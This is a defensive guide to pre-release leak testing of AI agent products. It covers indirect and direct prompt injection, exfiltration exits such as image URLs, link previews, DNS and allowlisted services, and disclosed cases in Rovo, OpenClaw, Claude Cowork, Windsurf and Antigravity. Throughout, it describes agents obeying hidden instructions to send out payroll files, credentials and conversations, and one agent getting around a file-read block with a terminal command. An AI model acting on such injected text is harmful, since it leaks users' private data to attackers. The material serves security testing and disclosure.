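# Testing AI agent products for data leaks before release, and what vendors must fix

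## How AI agents leak data, and who can prevent it

An AI agent product is software in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools, such as a browser, a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), an email account or a folder of files. Suppose a purchasing clerk asks an agent to summarise a price list from a parts supplier. On the last page, in white type on a white background, the list's author has added instructions for any software that opens the document to find the payroll file and email it to the author. The agent can read the company's shared drive, which contains the payroll file. It reads the file, emails it to the author, and gives the clerk a good summary of the prices.

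The hidden paragraph is a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker gets a model to follow. This one is indirect because the attacker put it in content that the agent read while doing another task. A direct injection comes in through the user's own input, such as when an employee pastes in a prompt that a stranger asked them to run. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it, and an exit is any route by which an agent can send data out. The exit here was email, but a web request or an image would also have worked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which the app loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's data included in the image's web address.

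A sandbox and an allowlist might have protected the payroll file. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files the agent can open and which connections it can make. An allowlist is the list of internet addresses that the environment lets the agent contact. A plain chatbot has less need of either. Chu points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) that a filter on input and output covers a model that takes in one text and returns another. An agent also has memory, plans and tools, each of which gives an attacker more to exploit.

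### The three conditions

The payroll file could leak only because the agent had access to private data, read text that an outsider controlled, and had a way to send data out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025).

Take away any one of the three and this kind of leak stops. If the agent can't open the payroll folder, it may follow the hidden paragraph to the letter and find nothing to send. If the clerk gives it only documents that trusted colleagues wrote, no outsider gets to instruct it. And if it has no email tool and can reach no outside address, it may fetch the payroll file and even paste the salaries into its summary, but only the clerk will see them. (The clerk probably shouldn't see them either, but that is a different problem.)

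Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns the idea into a design rule, under which an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session, at least until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse injections. Meta defines the last property more broadly than Willison does, to include changing things as well as communicating. This matters because an injected instruction can do harm without any data leaving. It could, for example, make the agent delete the payroll file, which blocking outbound communication would not prevent.

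Limiting an agent to two of the three conditions is harder than it looks, partly because a single tool can supply more than one. An email account, for example, holds private data and accepts text from anyone who knows the address. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, that supplied all three. It could read strangers' public comments, open private code, and publish the result.

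It is also difficult to identify every way an agent can send data out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for the user's approval before running many of the commands that could send data to an unknown address, but it ran ping without asking. Ping checks whether another machine responds. It first looks up the machine's name over the network, and that name can contain stolen data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes this among eleven real attacks on agents and finds that all eleven involved a failure to control where sensitive information could flow.

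The condition to remove is often the agent's ability to send data out, because an agent that summarises outsiders' documents has to read untrusted text, and one that sees none of the company's files isn't much use to a purchasing clerk. By mid-2025, Willison had collected dozens of reported leaks. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out and leaving the model unchanged.

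### Why the model cannot sort instructions from data

A more satisfying fix would be a model that reads the hidden paragraph and treats it only as text to summarise. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, where a visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by passing the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never runs the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever get such a fix. A model receives the clerk's request and the price list as one run of tokens, or word fragments, and uses them all in the same way to predict the next token. Developers can mark some tokens as data and train the model to give instructions priority over them, but the underlying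 mechanism still doesn't distinguish between the two, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable".

Developers wrap each stretch of text in a label that gives its source: the user, a tool, or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how weak those labels are. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal state. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. For the passages where the model had been reasoning, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% with all the labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words.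 The model's internal representation of the source therefore depended almost entirely on how the text sounded, not on its label. The same measure predicted leaks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model's confusion about the source was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that preventing every attack is impossible in any model that runs instructions and data through the same internal representation without an enforced separation between them. Part of the argument is that training covers a finite number of phrasings, while an attacker can word the same instruction in endlessly many ways. For products that rely on today's models, some risk therefore stays in the model however good the training gets. The proof doesn't establish how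 often attacks succeed, and it doesn't apply to a model with a separate channel for instructions.

### Defences in the model and limits around it

Defences against injection therefore act either on the model or on its environment. Vendors can train the model to refuse injected instructions, warn it about them in its standing instructions, or add a second model that screens what it reads, but these defences work only some of the time. Limits in the environment, such as a sandbox or an allowlist, block an action even if the model attempts it. For example, nobody can get an agent to send out a password that never enters the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly distinguishes what an agent tends to do from what it is able to do.

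In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a friendly request to run it, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The model's defences compare the agent's actions with what the user wants, so they were little help against this direct injection, where the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have helped, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

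In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) compared the two sorts of defence, using a fake secret and tools that only recorded what the agent tried to send. A model trained with a published method for resisting injections still leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials. An allowlist brought leaks to zero. So did splitting the agent in two, with one part that chooses the actions but never sees the web page, and another that reads the page but never holds the secret. The model in this comparison was small and is now old, so the 32.5% is weak evidence about current products. The zero results carry over better because they follow from the design of the defences. An allowlist checks only where the data is going, so it can stop a leak without recognising the attack, but it also blocks legitimate traffic to addresses nobody thought to include.

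Some safeguards fall in between. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer uses software to cap refunds. ChatGPT has a check meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This is better than trusting the model, but the check must recognise the information, and sometimes the user must pay attention. People's attention wanes, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests.

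Even a perfectly enforced hard limit doesn't help if the policy behind it is wrong. Anthropic found that its own approved address would accept file uploads to an attacker's account, so it now considers each address on an allowlist to be permission for everything an agent can do there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats checking whether policies match what people intended as an open research problem.

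### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also leak data by accident. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case that researchers at Glow Labs uncovered in September. Developers had asked coding agents to prove that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some of them posted the screenshots in public repositories, where anyone could download them. This happened with developers' agents at over 300 organisations. One manufacturer's screenshots showed a utility company's billing records.

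Agents show the same habit in controlled tests of office work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three agents twelve routine tasks with no attacker present. In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to people at two companies, using notes that also recorded that one company was thinking of suing the other. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute running them.

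Being good at a task doesn't seem to keep an agent from leaking data. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested fifteen agents on everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a shopping list, and twelve of them disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios. The researchers had searched for scenarios likely to cause leaks, so the rates are useful for comparing agents but not for predicting how often they leak in daily use. Among agents that included the required information more than 75% of the time, the share of attempted tasks with a leak ranged from 14% to 98%.

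A careless leak needs only two of Willison's conditions, private data and a way to send it out. Keeping outsiders' text away from the agent therefore does nothing to prevent careless leaks. Limiting what data the agent can access and where it can send it helps against both careless leaks and those caused by an attacker. A tester can check for injection by planting an instruction and watching whether the data arrives somewhere it shouldn't, but testing for careless leaks first requires somebody to decide what information the agent may appropriately share, and with whom. What follows is mainly about leaks that an attacker causes.

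### Who controls what

Four parties share responsibility for preventing such leaks. The model supplier trains the language model and so influences how often it follows an injected instruction. The vendor builds and sells the product around the model. It picks the tools, builds the sandbox, sets the default allowlist and decides which actions need a person's approval. One company can be both, as Anthropic is with Claude Code, but a vendor may also rent its model from another company.

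The distinction matters because a model and a product built on it can behave differently. When Rahman and Kim connected directly to OpenAI's GPT-4o, web pages made it leak data in up to 100% of trials, but the same pages caused no leaks in 48 trials on ChatGPT. The researchers couldn't tell which part of the product was responsible, and ChatGPT may have been running a different model. Still, a model supplier's test results are weak evidence about a vendor's product, because the vendor can add protections the model lacks or ways for data to leave that the supplier never tested.

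The buyer, the organisation that uses the product, decides which folders and accounts the agent can reach, which extra tools staff may connect, and often what goes on the allowlist. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, a business customer's administrators can restrict which folders the agent opens and which locally installed connectors it uses. The buyer's choices can undo a vendor's safeguards. Willison warns that vendors can't protect people who mix tools from different sources and assemble all three conditions themselves. There may also be nobody at the buyer responsible for these choices. In 93% of the screenshot cases that Markovic describes, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. Glow Labs advised putting the company's security team in charge of how agents are configured.

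The tester may work for the vendor, for the buyer or independently. The tester chooses which documents to poison, which outgoing channels to monitor and what to report, but has no control over the product. If a test shows that the clerk's agent emails payroll files to strangers, only the vendor or the buyer can stop it, the vendor by restricting the email tool or the buyer by moving the files out of the agent's reach.

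## Setting up a leak test before release

A thorough leak test starts with three lists: the private data the agent can reach, the places where an outsider's text can come in, and the exits through which data can leave. The tester then pairs the entry points with the exits in a table and chooses which pairs to try first. Giving the clerk's agent one poisoned price list and watching what happens to the payroll file would check only one route. OpenAI uses the same idea in ChatGPT's defences and calls it source-sink analysis. The source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link.

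### Listing the data and the entry points

The list of private data covers everything the agent can read while a typical user is signed in, including things the task doesn't need. Alongside personal, financial and health records, Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, counts access keys, uploaded files and anything the user has told the agent to remember. Connected services can make the list very long. The security firm Varonis asked Rovo, the AI assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, what it could read. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, Rovo listed Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace as well as Atlassian's own products. (An agent can be wrong about its own access, so it's worth checking the answer against the account's permissions.)

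Web pages, incoming email and shared files are the obvious entry points. Tool results are also entry points, because a search result or a support ticket may contain a stranger's words, and so is memory. Chu describes a poisoned document, picked up in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Chu also warns about tools from outside suppliers, because an agent reads each tool's description to learn how to use it, and the description can contain hidden instructions.

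Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any web address that comes up in conversation and pass the page's title and description to the model without the user asking. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in a page's title, description, body and link text. With the simplest version of the attack, a small model leaked data in at least 29 of 30 runs for each of these places. A tester who plants instructions only in the body would leave the other three untested.

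### Finding the exits

Most exits work because a web address can carry data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that opening a link sends the address to the site, and that sites commonly log the addresses people request. If an agent adds a salary to the end of an address on an attacker's site and opens it, the salary appears in the attacker's log, even if no such page exists. In a test, the attacker's site is replaced by a logging server, which is a web server the tester owns that records every request it receives.

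Images are the simplest case, because a product may load them without a click, as ChatGPT's Mac app did. The tester plants an instruction to include an image from the logging server in the reply, then watches the server for a request as the reply appears. An ordinary link needs a click, unless the product opens it in advance. Each of a product's apps needs its own check. OpenAI began screening addresses in ChatGPT in December 2023, but according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the macOS and iOS apps lacked the protection.

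Link previews in chat applications can also leak data without the user clicking the link, because the application requests the linked page to show its title and a picture. This request comes from the application, so it may not appear in a record of the agent's own network traffic, and the tester has to check the logging server.

An agent with a web-fetch tool opens web addresses itself. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave a test agent an invented secret, then sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions to pass the secret to their server. They used a different address for each attack, a method worth copying because it lets testers match every entry in the server's log to an attack. With one try per attack, the success rate ranged from 0% to 72.4%, depending on the model. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, reports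 that Anthropic also warns developers that its fetch tool carries this risk when Claude handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data. A search tool on its own sends the query to the search provider, where an attacker usually can't read it, but it often comes with a tool for opening the results.

Data can also leave through a service the company already trusts. Anthropic learned this when an approved address accepted uploads to an attacker's account. Willison describes an Atlassian connector that could put private data in replies to tickets filed by the public, where an attacker could read it. Because this kind of traffic looks normal, the tester needs a second account on the service, to play the attacker, and checks what that account can see. For outgoing messages such as email and calendar invitations, the tester sets up a mailbox that has no reason to receive anything and checks whether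 anything arrives. The tester also notes whether the product asks the user before sending, and whether it shows the user what will be sent.

Domain-name lookups, the exit that ping opened in Claude Code, don't appear in a web server's log. To observe them, the tester registers a domain and runs the name server that answers lookups for it. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) showed that lookups could leave a "Sandbox" mode for running agents' code that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had advertised as completely isolated. AWS closed the route after BeyondTrust published its findings.

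Data may also leave through a sub-agent, a second agent that takes over part of the task and may have wider permissions than the main one. Rovo's ResearchAgent can browse any website over many steps, and Varonis got it to send internal data out. The audit trail resembled ordinary research, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The tester should list each sub-agent's tools separately and record every handover between agents.

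Before planting any instructions, the tester can check the routes data could take out of the agent. Acting as the agent's user, the tester asks it to open a page on the logging server or post a link to one. If the server receives a request, that route is open, regardless of how the model later responds to injected text.

### Choosing which pairs to test first

Suppose the clerk's company is considering an office assistant that reads email, opens files on the shared drive, looks up web pages and keeps notes between sessions. It can reply in its own window or in the team's chat application, and it runs small programs in a sandbox. It asks the user before emailing a new address. Its four entry points and five exits make 20 pairs.

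| Entry point | Image in the reply | Web-fetch tool | Link preview in chat | Domain-name lookup | Outgoing email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | **First batch** | **First batch** | **First batch** | **First batch** | Later: needs approval |
| Shared file | Later: exit covered | **First batch** | Later: exit covered | Later: exit covered | Later: needs approval |
| Web page | Later: exit covered | **First batch** | Later: exit covered | Later: exit covered | Later: needs approval |
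| Memory | Later: two sessions | Later: two sessions | Later: two sessions | Later: two sessions | Later: two sessions |

Testing memory can wait because an attacker can't write to it directly. The attacker's instruction has to arrive through another entry point and take effect in a later session, so every test takes two sessions. Postponing memory leaves 15 pairs to test. Outgoing email can also wait because a person has a chance to stop the message, and postponing it leaves 12 pairs.

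Whether an exit is open rarely depends on who wrote the instruction, so the first batch can be limited to six tests. In four of them, the tester puts the instruction in an incoming email, which any stranger can send, and tries each of the four remaining exits. In the other two, the tester puts it in the shared file and then in the web page, and tries only the web-fetch tool. In each test, the tester should try to extract the most damaging record the assistant can reach, which here is the payroll file.

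If one of the six pairs leaks data, the tester tries the same exit from the other entry points. If none does, the other 14 still need testing before release. The approval step is weak protection, given how readily Claude Code's users approved requests. The shortcut also fails for a product that treats sources differently, for example by switching off the fetch tool after the assistant reads a web page but not after it reads an email.

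### Building a safe test bench

The bench has to prove a leak without putting anyone's real data at risk. The tester invents the records, such as a payroll file for fictional employees, and plants a different canary in each one. A canary is a unique, harmless marker. If it arrives on the logging server, the tester knows that data leaked and which record it came from. The tester also owns every account involved, including the attacker's and the victim's. When Rahman and Kim tested ChatGPT, they used their own account, an invented secret and a destination they controlled.

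Each poisoned document needs a clean copy without the planted instruction. Rahman and Kim count an attack as successful only if the agent keeps the secret when it reads the clean copy and leaks it when it reads the poisoned one. Without that comparison, a tester could blame the attack for a leak that would have happened anyway. Clean runs also show whether the test setup produces false alarms. In Lan and colleagues' 120 clean runs, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

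Leaks show up in the server's log, but the agent's reply may give no sign of them. In Lan and colleagues' main experiment, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs. Its reply looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so a tester who read only the replies would have missed nearly every leak. The success rate is weak evidence about commercial products, because the researchers used a small model with minimal standing instructions and put the secret directly in its context.

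Searching the log for the complete canary can miss leaks. When the planted instructions made the agent split the secret across several requests, the share of runs with sensitive data in the first request fell from 97% to 26%. The tester should search all the requests in a run for pieces and encoded versions of the canary.

The tester records the date, settings, app, and product and model versions with each result. A vendor can change the model behind a product without renaming the product, and then nobody can tell which model an undated result applies to. One run per pair isn't enough, since the same attack can fail once and work the next time.

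The tester starts with the default settings because many customers will never change them. To see what each protective setting achieves, the tester then turns them on one at a time and repeats the pairs that leaked.

An outside tester should get the vendor's written permission before starting, and the permission should name the accounts, dates and kinds of attack. Lan and colleagues avoided commercial products because of terms of service and legal risk. The vendor's permission may not be enough if the test also uses another company's systems, as a test of link previews in Slack does.

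### Atlassian Rovo: a leak with web search switched off

Atlassian's Rovo works across Jira, where teams track their work as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published by the AI security firm PromptArmor on 5 August 2026, describes an attack that starts when a user uploads a file from the internet and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the file makes Rovo add the tickets and documents it finds to a web address on the attacker's site, then open that address. Rovo doesn't ask for approval, and a user who returns to the chat later sees only some suggested ticket updates.

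PromptArmor reports that the attack worked even with web search switched off for the whole organisation. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it the tool for opening search results. That tool would open any address, including one Rovo had just put together from private data. An administrator could easily assume that switching web search off stops Rovo from reaching the web. The Hacker News (2026) found nothing on Atlassian's page about whether the setting covers addresses that the assistant composes. Because the names of settings can be misleading, testers should list the ways data can leave by the tools the agent has.

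An administrator can block Rovo for one Jira application, but Rovo's chat and search remain available if Rovo is still enabled for any other Jira application on the same site.

The evidence for the web-search finding comes from PromptArmor alone. The firm calls the attack "zero-click", but only the sending of the data needs no click. The victim still has to give Rovo the poisoned file and ask for something. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number, but says it heard nothing further despite two follow-ups. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix.

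On 8 July, Atlassian fixed a different route into Rovo. Varonis had found that a link could put an attacker's instructions into Rovo's chat box, and that one click by a signed-in user would run them. Almost a month later, PromptArmor said the file attack still worked. A tester who retested only the link after the fix could have passed a product that still leaked through an uploaded file.

### Link previews: an exit in someone else's product

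Willison's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do* (2024) warned that link previews in Slack and Discord could leak data from a chatbot. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* showed that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people often use through messaging apps, was exposed by default on Telegram. An injected instruction makes the agent put private data into a link in its reply. Telegram requests the linked page to create a preview as soon as the reply arrives, so the data leaks even if the user never clicks the link. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams (with agents built in Copilot Studio) among the platforms at risk.

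PromptArmor set up a public site where people could test their own combinations of agent and messaging app. The site showed whether an agent's message had triggered a preview and what data the request carried. It also recorded which preview software made each request, such as Slack's or Telegram's, which helps a tester work out whose product opened the link.

It's less clear who should fix the problem, because the agent's developer and the messaging company each built only part of the system. PromptArmor says messaging companies should let developers control previews, and agent developers should use those controls or pass the choice on to users.

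When a messaging app allows link previews to be turned off, the agent's vendor has more responsibility than the messaging company, because the vendor knows that an agent wrote the message, while the messaging company sees a link much like any other. Slack already let apps turn off previews for the messages they post when Willison wrote about the risk in 2024, and turning them off for OpenClaw on Telegram takes one line in a configuration file. If the messaging app has no such setting, the vendor can remove unfamiliar links from the agent's messages or stop supporting that app. Either way, the vendor has to test the agent inside each messaging app it supports, because the leak appears only when the two work together.

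### Common errors

One common error is to test the bare model instead of the product. Rall and colleagues' success rates, for instance, apply only to models in a simple test agent with no other defences. A product test can also be too narrow. Rahman and Kim found no leaks in 48 trials on ChatGPT, but they checked only whether the secret appeared in the reply and didn't use any connected services. The result is therefore little evidence about whether data could leak through such services.

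Testing only hardened settings can miss leaks in the default ones. A tester who had turned off link previews in OpenClaw would have reported no leak through them on Telegram, while everyone using the default settings remained exposed.

The third mistake is to treat a model's refusal as proof that data can't leak by that route. Rahman and Kim tried ten kinds of openly worded attack on GPT-4o, 20 times each, and none worked. When they reworded one of those attacks in several ways, without changing what it would leak, the most effective wordings succeeded every time.

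The tester records separately whether the agent tried to send the data and whether any of it arrived. Lan and colleagues did this when they compared defences, testing each in 30 runs. With a warning in its standing instructions, the agent tried to send the data in 67% of runs, and every attempt succeeded. With an allowlist that excluded the attacker's site, the agent tried in every run, but no data arrived.

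## Checking whether a disclosed leak exists in another product

When researchers disclose a leak in one AI agent product, the makers and buyers of similar products need to know whether theirs has it too. A tester does better to work out what the leak depended on and look for that in the other product than to reuse the original attack text. The researchers wrote that text for one product's tools and one model's behavior, and they often withhold it until the flaw is fixed.

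### From a published report to a test

A leak caused by an attacker depends on four things: private data the agent can reach, a way for the attacker's text to reach the agent, a way for data to get out, and the absence of a check that would have stopped the transfer. Willison's lethal trifecta covers the first three. The missing check usually distinguishes one leak from another, so the tester should describe it precisely. For example, "the agent can upload files to an approved storage service, and nothing checks whose account they go to" is specific enough to test and applies to any product, while "the agent can send data out" is too vague.

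The tester then looks for a counterpart to each condition in the new product. Suppose the office assistant that the clerk's company is considering has a sandbox that is allowed to contact the cloud service where the company stores its files. The payroll file is the private data, an incoming email is the entry point, and the storage service is the exit. The tester still has to find out whether the sandbox would let the assistant sign in to somebody else's storage account. The vendor may know, but a test is more reliable.

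If the product lacks one of the conditions the leak depends on, the leak can't happen in that form. The tester records which condition is missing and needs to test that it is actually absent. An administrator who switched off Rovo's web search would have thought data could no longer leave that way, but it still could.

To reproduce the leak, the tester writes new instructions that suit the new product and plants canaries in the data. The tester then does two control runs to find out what caused the result. The first is the usual clean run, without the planted instructions. In the second, the tester keeps the instructions but blocks the route described in the published report, for example by taking the storage service off the allowlist. If the canary still arrives, data is leaving by another route, and a repair modelled on that report won't block it.

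The tester also repeats the attack from another entry point and with another model, changing one thing at a time. If the leak persists through both changes and stops only when the sandbox rejects other people's accounts, the vendor has to fix the sandbox. If changing the model is enough to stop the leak, data can still get out, and only the new model's refusal protects it. The tester records which change stopped the leak so the vendor knows what to fix.

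### The Claude Files API leak

In autumn 2025, Claude could write and run code in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic had recently let that code make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited requests to a short list of sites, mostly ones that programmers download software from. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, noticed that the first address on the list was the one programs use to reach Anthropic's own services. One of these services, the Files API, stores files in whichever Anthropic account matches the API key, a secret code sent with each request.

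Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack that starts when the victim asks Claude to summarise a document the attacker wrote. Hidden instructions in the document make Claude save the victim's last conversation as a file in the sandbox and upload it to the attacker's account using the attacker's API key. One upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, far more than fits in a web address. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, network access was on by default on certain plans.

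Rehberger reported the leak on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a service that companies use to receive such reports. An hour later, the report was closed as out of scope on the grounds that the leak was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, because the default network settings let the data out. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that leaks of this kind were in scope and said a process error had led to the closure.

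The disagreement affects where else a tester should look. A better model may solve the problem if the model is at fault, but if the network settings are at fault, the leak will turn up in any product that uses the same settings. On 12 January 2026, Anthropic launched one such product, Claude Cowork, as a "research preview" (Willison, 2026), an early release that usually comes with warnings about its limits. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same leak in Cowork.

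| Condition | Claude's code sandbox, October 2025 | Claude Cowork, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The user's past conversations | Files in a folder the user had connected |
| Entry point | A document the user asked Claude to summarise | A Word document posing as a "skill", a file that tells Claude how to do a task |
| Exit | Anthropic's Files API | Anthropic's Files API |
| Missing check | Whose account received the upload | Whose account received the upload |

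In PromptArmor's demonstration, the folder held confidential property files. The hidden instructions told Cowork to upload the largest file it could find, a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers. Cowork did not ask the user for approval.

PromptArmor ran this attack on Claude Haiku, a small model. It also got Opus 4.5, a larger model known to resist injections better, to leak customer records by the same route, but in a different scenario, where a developer building an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide. The results show that the route also works on a stronger model, but not how much harder that model was to fool, because PromptArmor changed the scenario as well as the model. PromptArmor adds that the instructions could have come from a web page or a connected tool. This is likely, since the upload that leaks the data works the same way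 whoever wrote the instructions, but both demonstrations used instructions in uploaded files.

Neither Rehberger nor PromptArmor describes a control run. That matters less than usual for this leak, because finding a victim's file in the attacker's account, uploaded with the attacker's key, leaves little doubt about how it got there.

Anthropic explained the cause in May 2026. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's services to work, so the allowlist had to include their address. The sandbox's traffic passes through a program called a proxy, which checked that each request was going to an approved destination but didn't check whose key it carried. The files left the sandbox even though every part of it worked as its designers intended.

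The fix is another proxy, which runs inside the virtual machine (a simulated computer) where Cowork runs code. It passes a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the token issued to that machine for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could get Anthropic's servers to fetch things on the agent's behalf. Anthropic couldn't do the check on its servers because the attacker's key is valid and a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. The request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine. Rehberger had suggested much the same fix in October, proposing that the sandbox be allowed to communicate only with the signed-in user's account.

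Anthropic doesn't say when the repair shipped. On 16 January, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine. Cowork became available on Anthropic's $20-a-month plan the same day. Anthropic was describing the leak as fixed by 30 May, when Willison (2026) linked to its explanation. The only more precise date comes from a personal blog post, Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, which puts the update in mid-February and calls it partial, but gives no source. The repair therefore probably reached users between mid-January and the end of May.

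It's also unclear whether the repair covers Claude's chat product, where Rehberger found the leak. Anthropic describes the repair only for Cowork, and the chat product runs code in a different kind of sandbox. Anyone relying on the chat product should test it separately.

### What an allowlist permits

The owner of an allowlist may add an address for one purpose, but the agent, and whoever is instructing it, can use every function available there. Anthropic therefore now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address.

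The approved addresses under the "Package managers only" setting also included GitHub, where anyone with an account can publish, although the setting's name suggests it only allows software downloads. Approving an address doesn't by itself limit traffic to downloads. Rehberger warned that other addresses on the list might allow similar attacks.

Other vendors have approved addresses that outsiders could use. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a leak that Rehberger published on 1 August 2025. ChatGPT loaded images only from approved addresses, but these included Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, where anyone can rent space and turn on logging. An attacker could therefore make ChatGPT load an image from the attacker's own storage and read the stolen data in the log.

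In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reported a more direct example. Antigravity is Google's code editor with built-in agents, one of which can use a web browser. Google limited that browser to an allowlist, but the default list included a public site where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. Security researchers often use this site for harmless testing. The browser agent opened an address there with the user's cloud credentials attached.

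For each address on an allowlist, a tester checks whether an outsider can open an account there, whether the agent can upload or post anything, and whether account holders can see a log of requests. The tester also checks whether the service will forward a request to another address, because then the allowlist no longer limits where data can go. If any answer is yes, the tester adds the address to the list of exits. The vendor can remove it from the allowlist, permit only the functions the product needs, or restrict it to the user's own account, as Anthropic did.

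### From Windsurf to Google Antigravity

Antigravity also had leaks that researchers had already reported in another product. Windsurf is a code editor with an agent that can read a developer's files. On 30 May 2025, Rehberger told Windsurf's maker that hidden instructions in a source file could make the agent send out the developer's secrets. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* describes how the secrets could leave through a tool called read_url_content, which opened web addresses without asking the user, or through the chat window, which loaded images from untrusted sites.

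According to Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* (2025), Windsurf acknowledged the report within days but didn't answer further questions, so Rehberger published the findings after three months. Windsurf then said it would work on fixes but gave no date.

Two security firms reported leaks to Windsurf over the same summer. Tenable (2025) wrote on 15 July and learned in August that the bug was in a priority queue. In September, when Windsurf said it was still thinking through a solution, Tenable suggested making read_url_content require approval. HiddenLayer (2025) reported its leak on 1 August, heard nothing, and published on 17 October. In HiddenLayer's small test, the researcher put a made-up key in a project, planted instructions in the project's README (the file that introduces a project to new readers), and watched the key arrive at a logging address. The key arrived even with automatic execution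 switched off, so that setting did not prevent this leak.

Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's code and in November released Antigravity, which is based on that code. Rehberger wondered whether Antigravity had inherited Windsurf's flaws. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published on 25 November, reports five problems. Two were the same leaks found in Windsurf, one through read_url_content and the other through images. In both, the agent read a file where developers often keep passwords and keys, and sent its contents to an outside server.

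A tester could have predicted this from traces of Windsurf in the new product. The URL-reading tool had kept its name, and Hacktron, while looking for a different flaw, found that Antigravity's code still used a label containing "codeium", Windsurf's former name. Such traces help a tester decide what to try first, but they can't show that a leak remains, because Google might have added a check without changing the names. To find out, Rehberger wrote new attack instructions for Antigravity and recorded the results.

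However, retesting the old leaks wasn't enough to find every way data could leave Antigravity, because PromptArmor found a leak through the browser that differs from both of Rehberger's. In PromptArmor's attack, the default settings stopped Antigravity's agent from opening the credentials file with its file-reading tool, so the agent printed the contents with a terminal command. When a published report describes a block on access to a file, the tester should try every tool that can read files.

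Google began listing such problems publicly after the first reports came in. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, reports that Google's page for bug hunters classed data leaks and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues". Google offered no reward for reporting them and said it was working on fixes. A Hacker News commenter quotes the page as saying that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement", which means that only the model's caution protected the files. Google had told another researcher, who reported the image leak, that the leak was intended behaviour.

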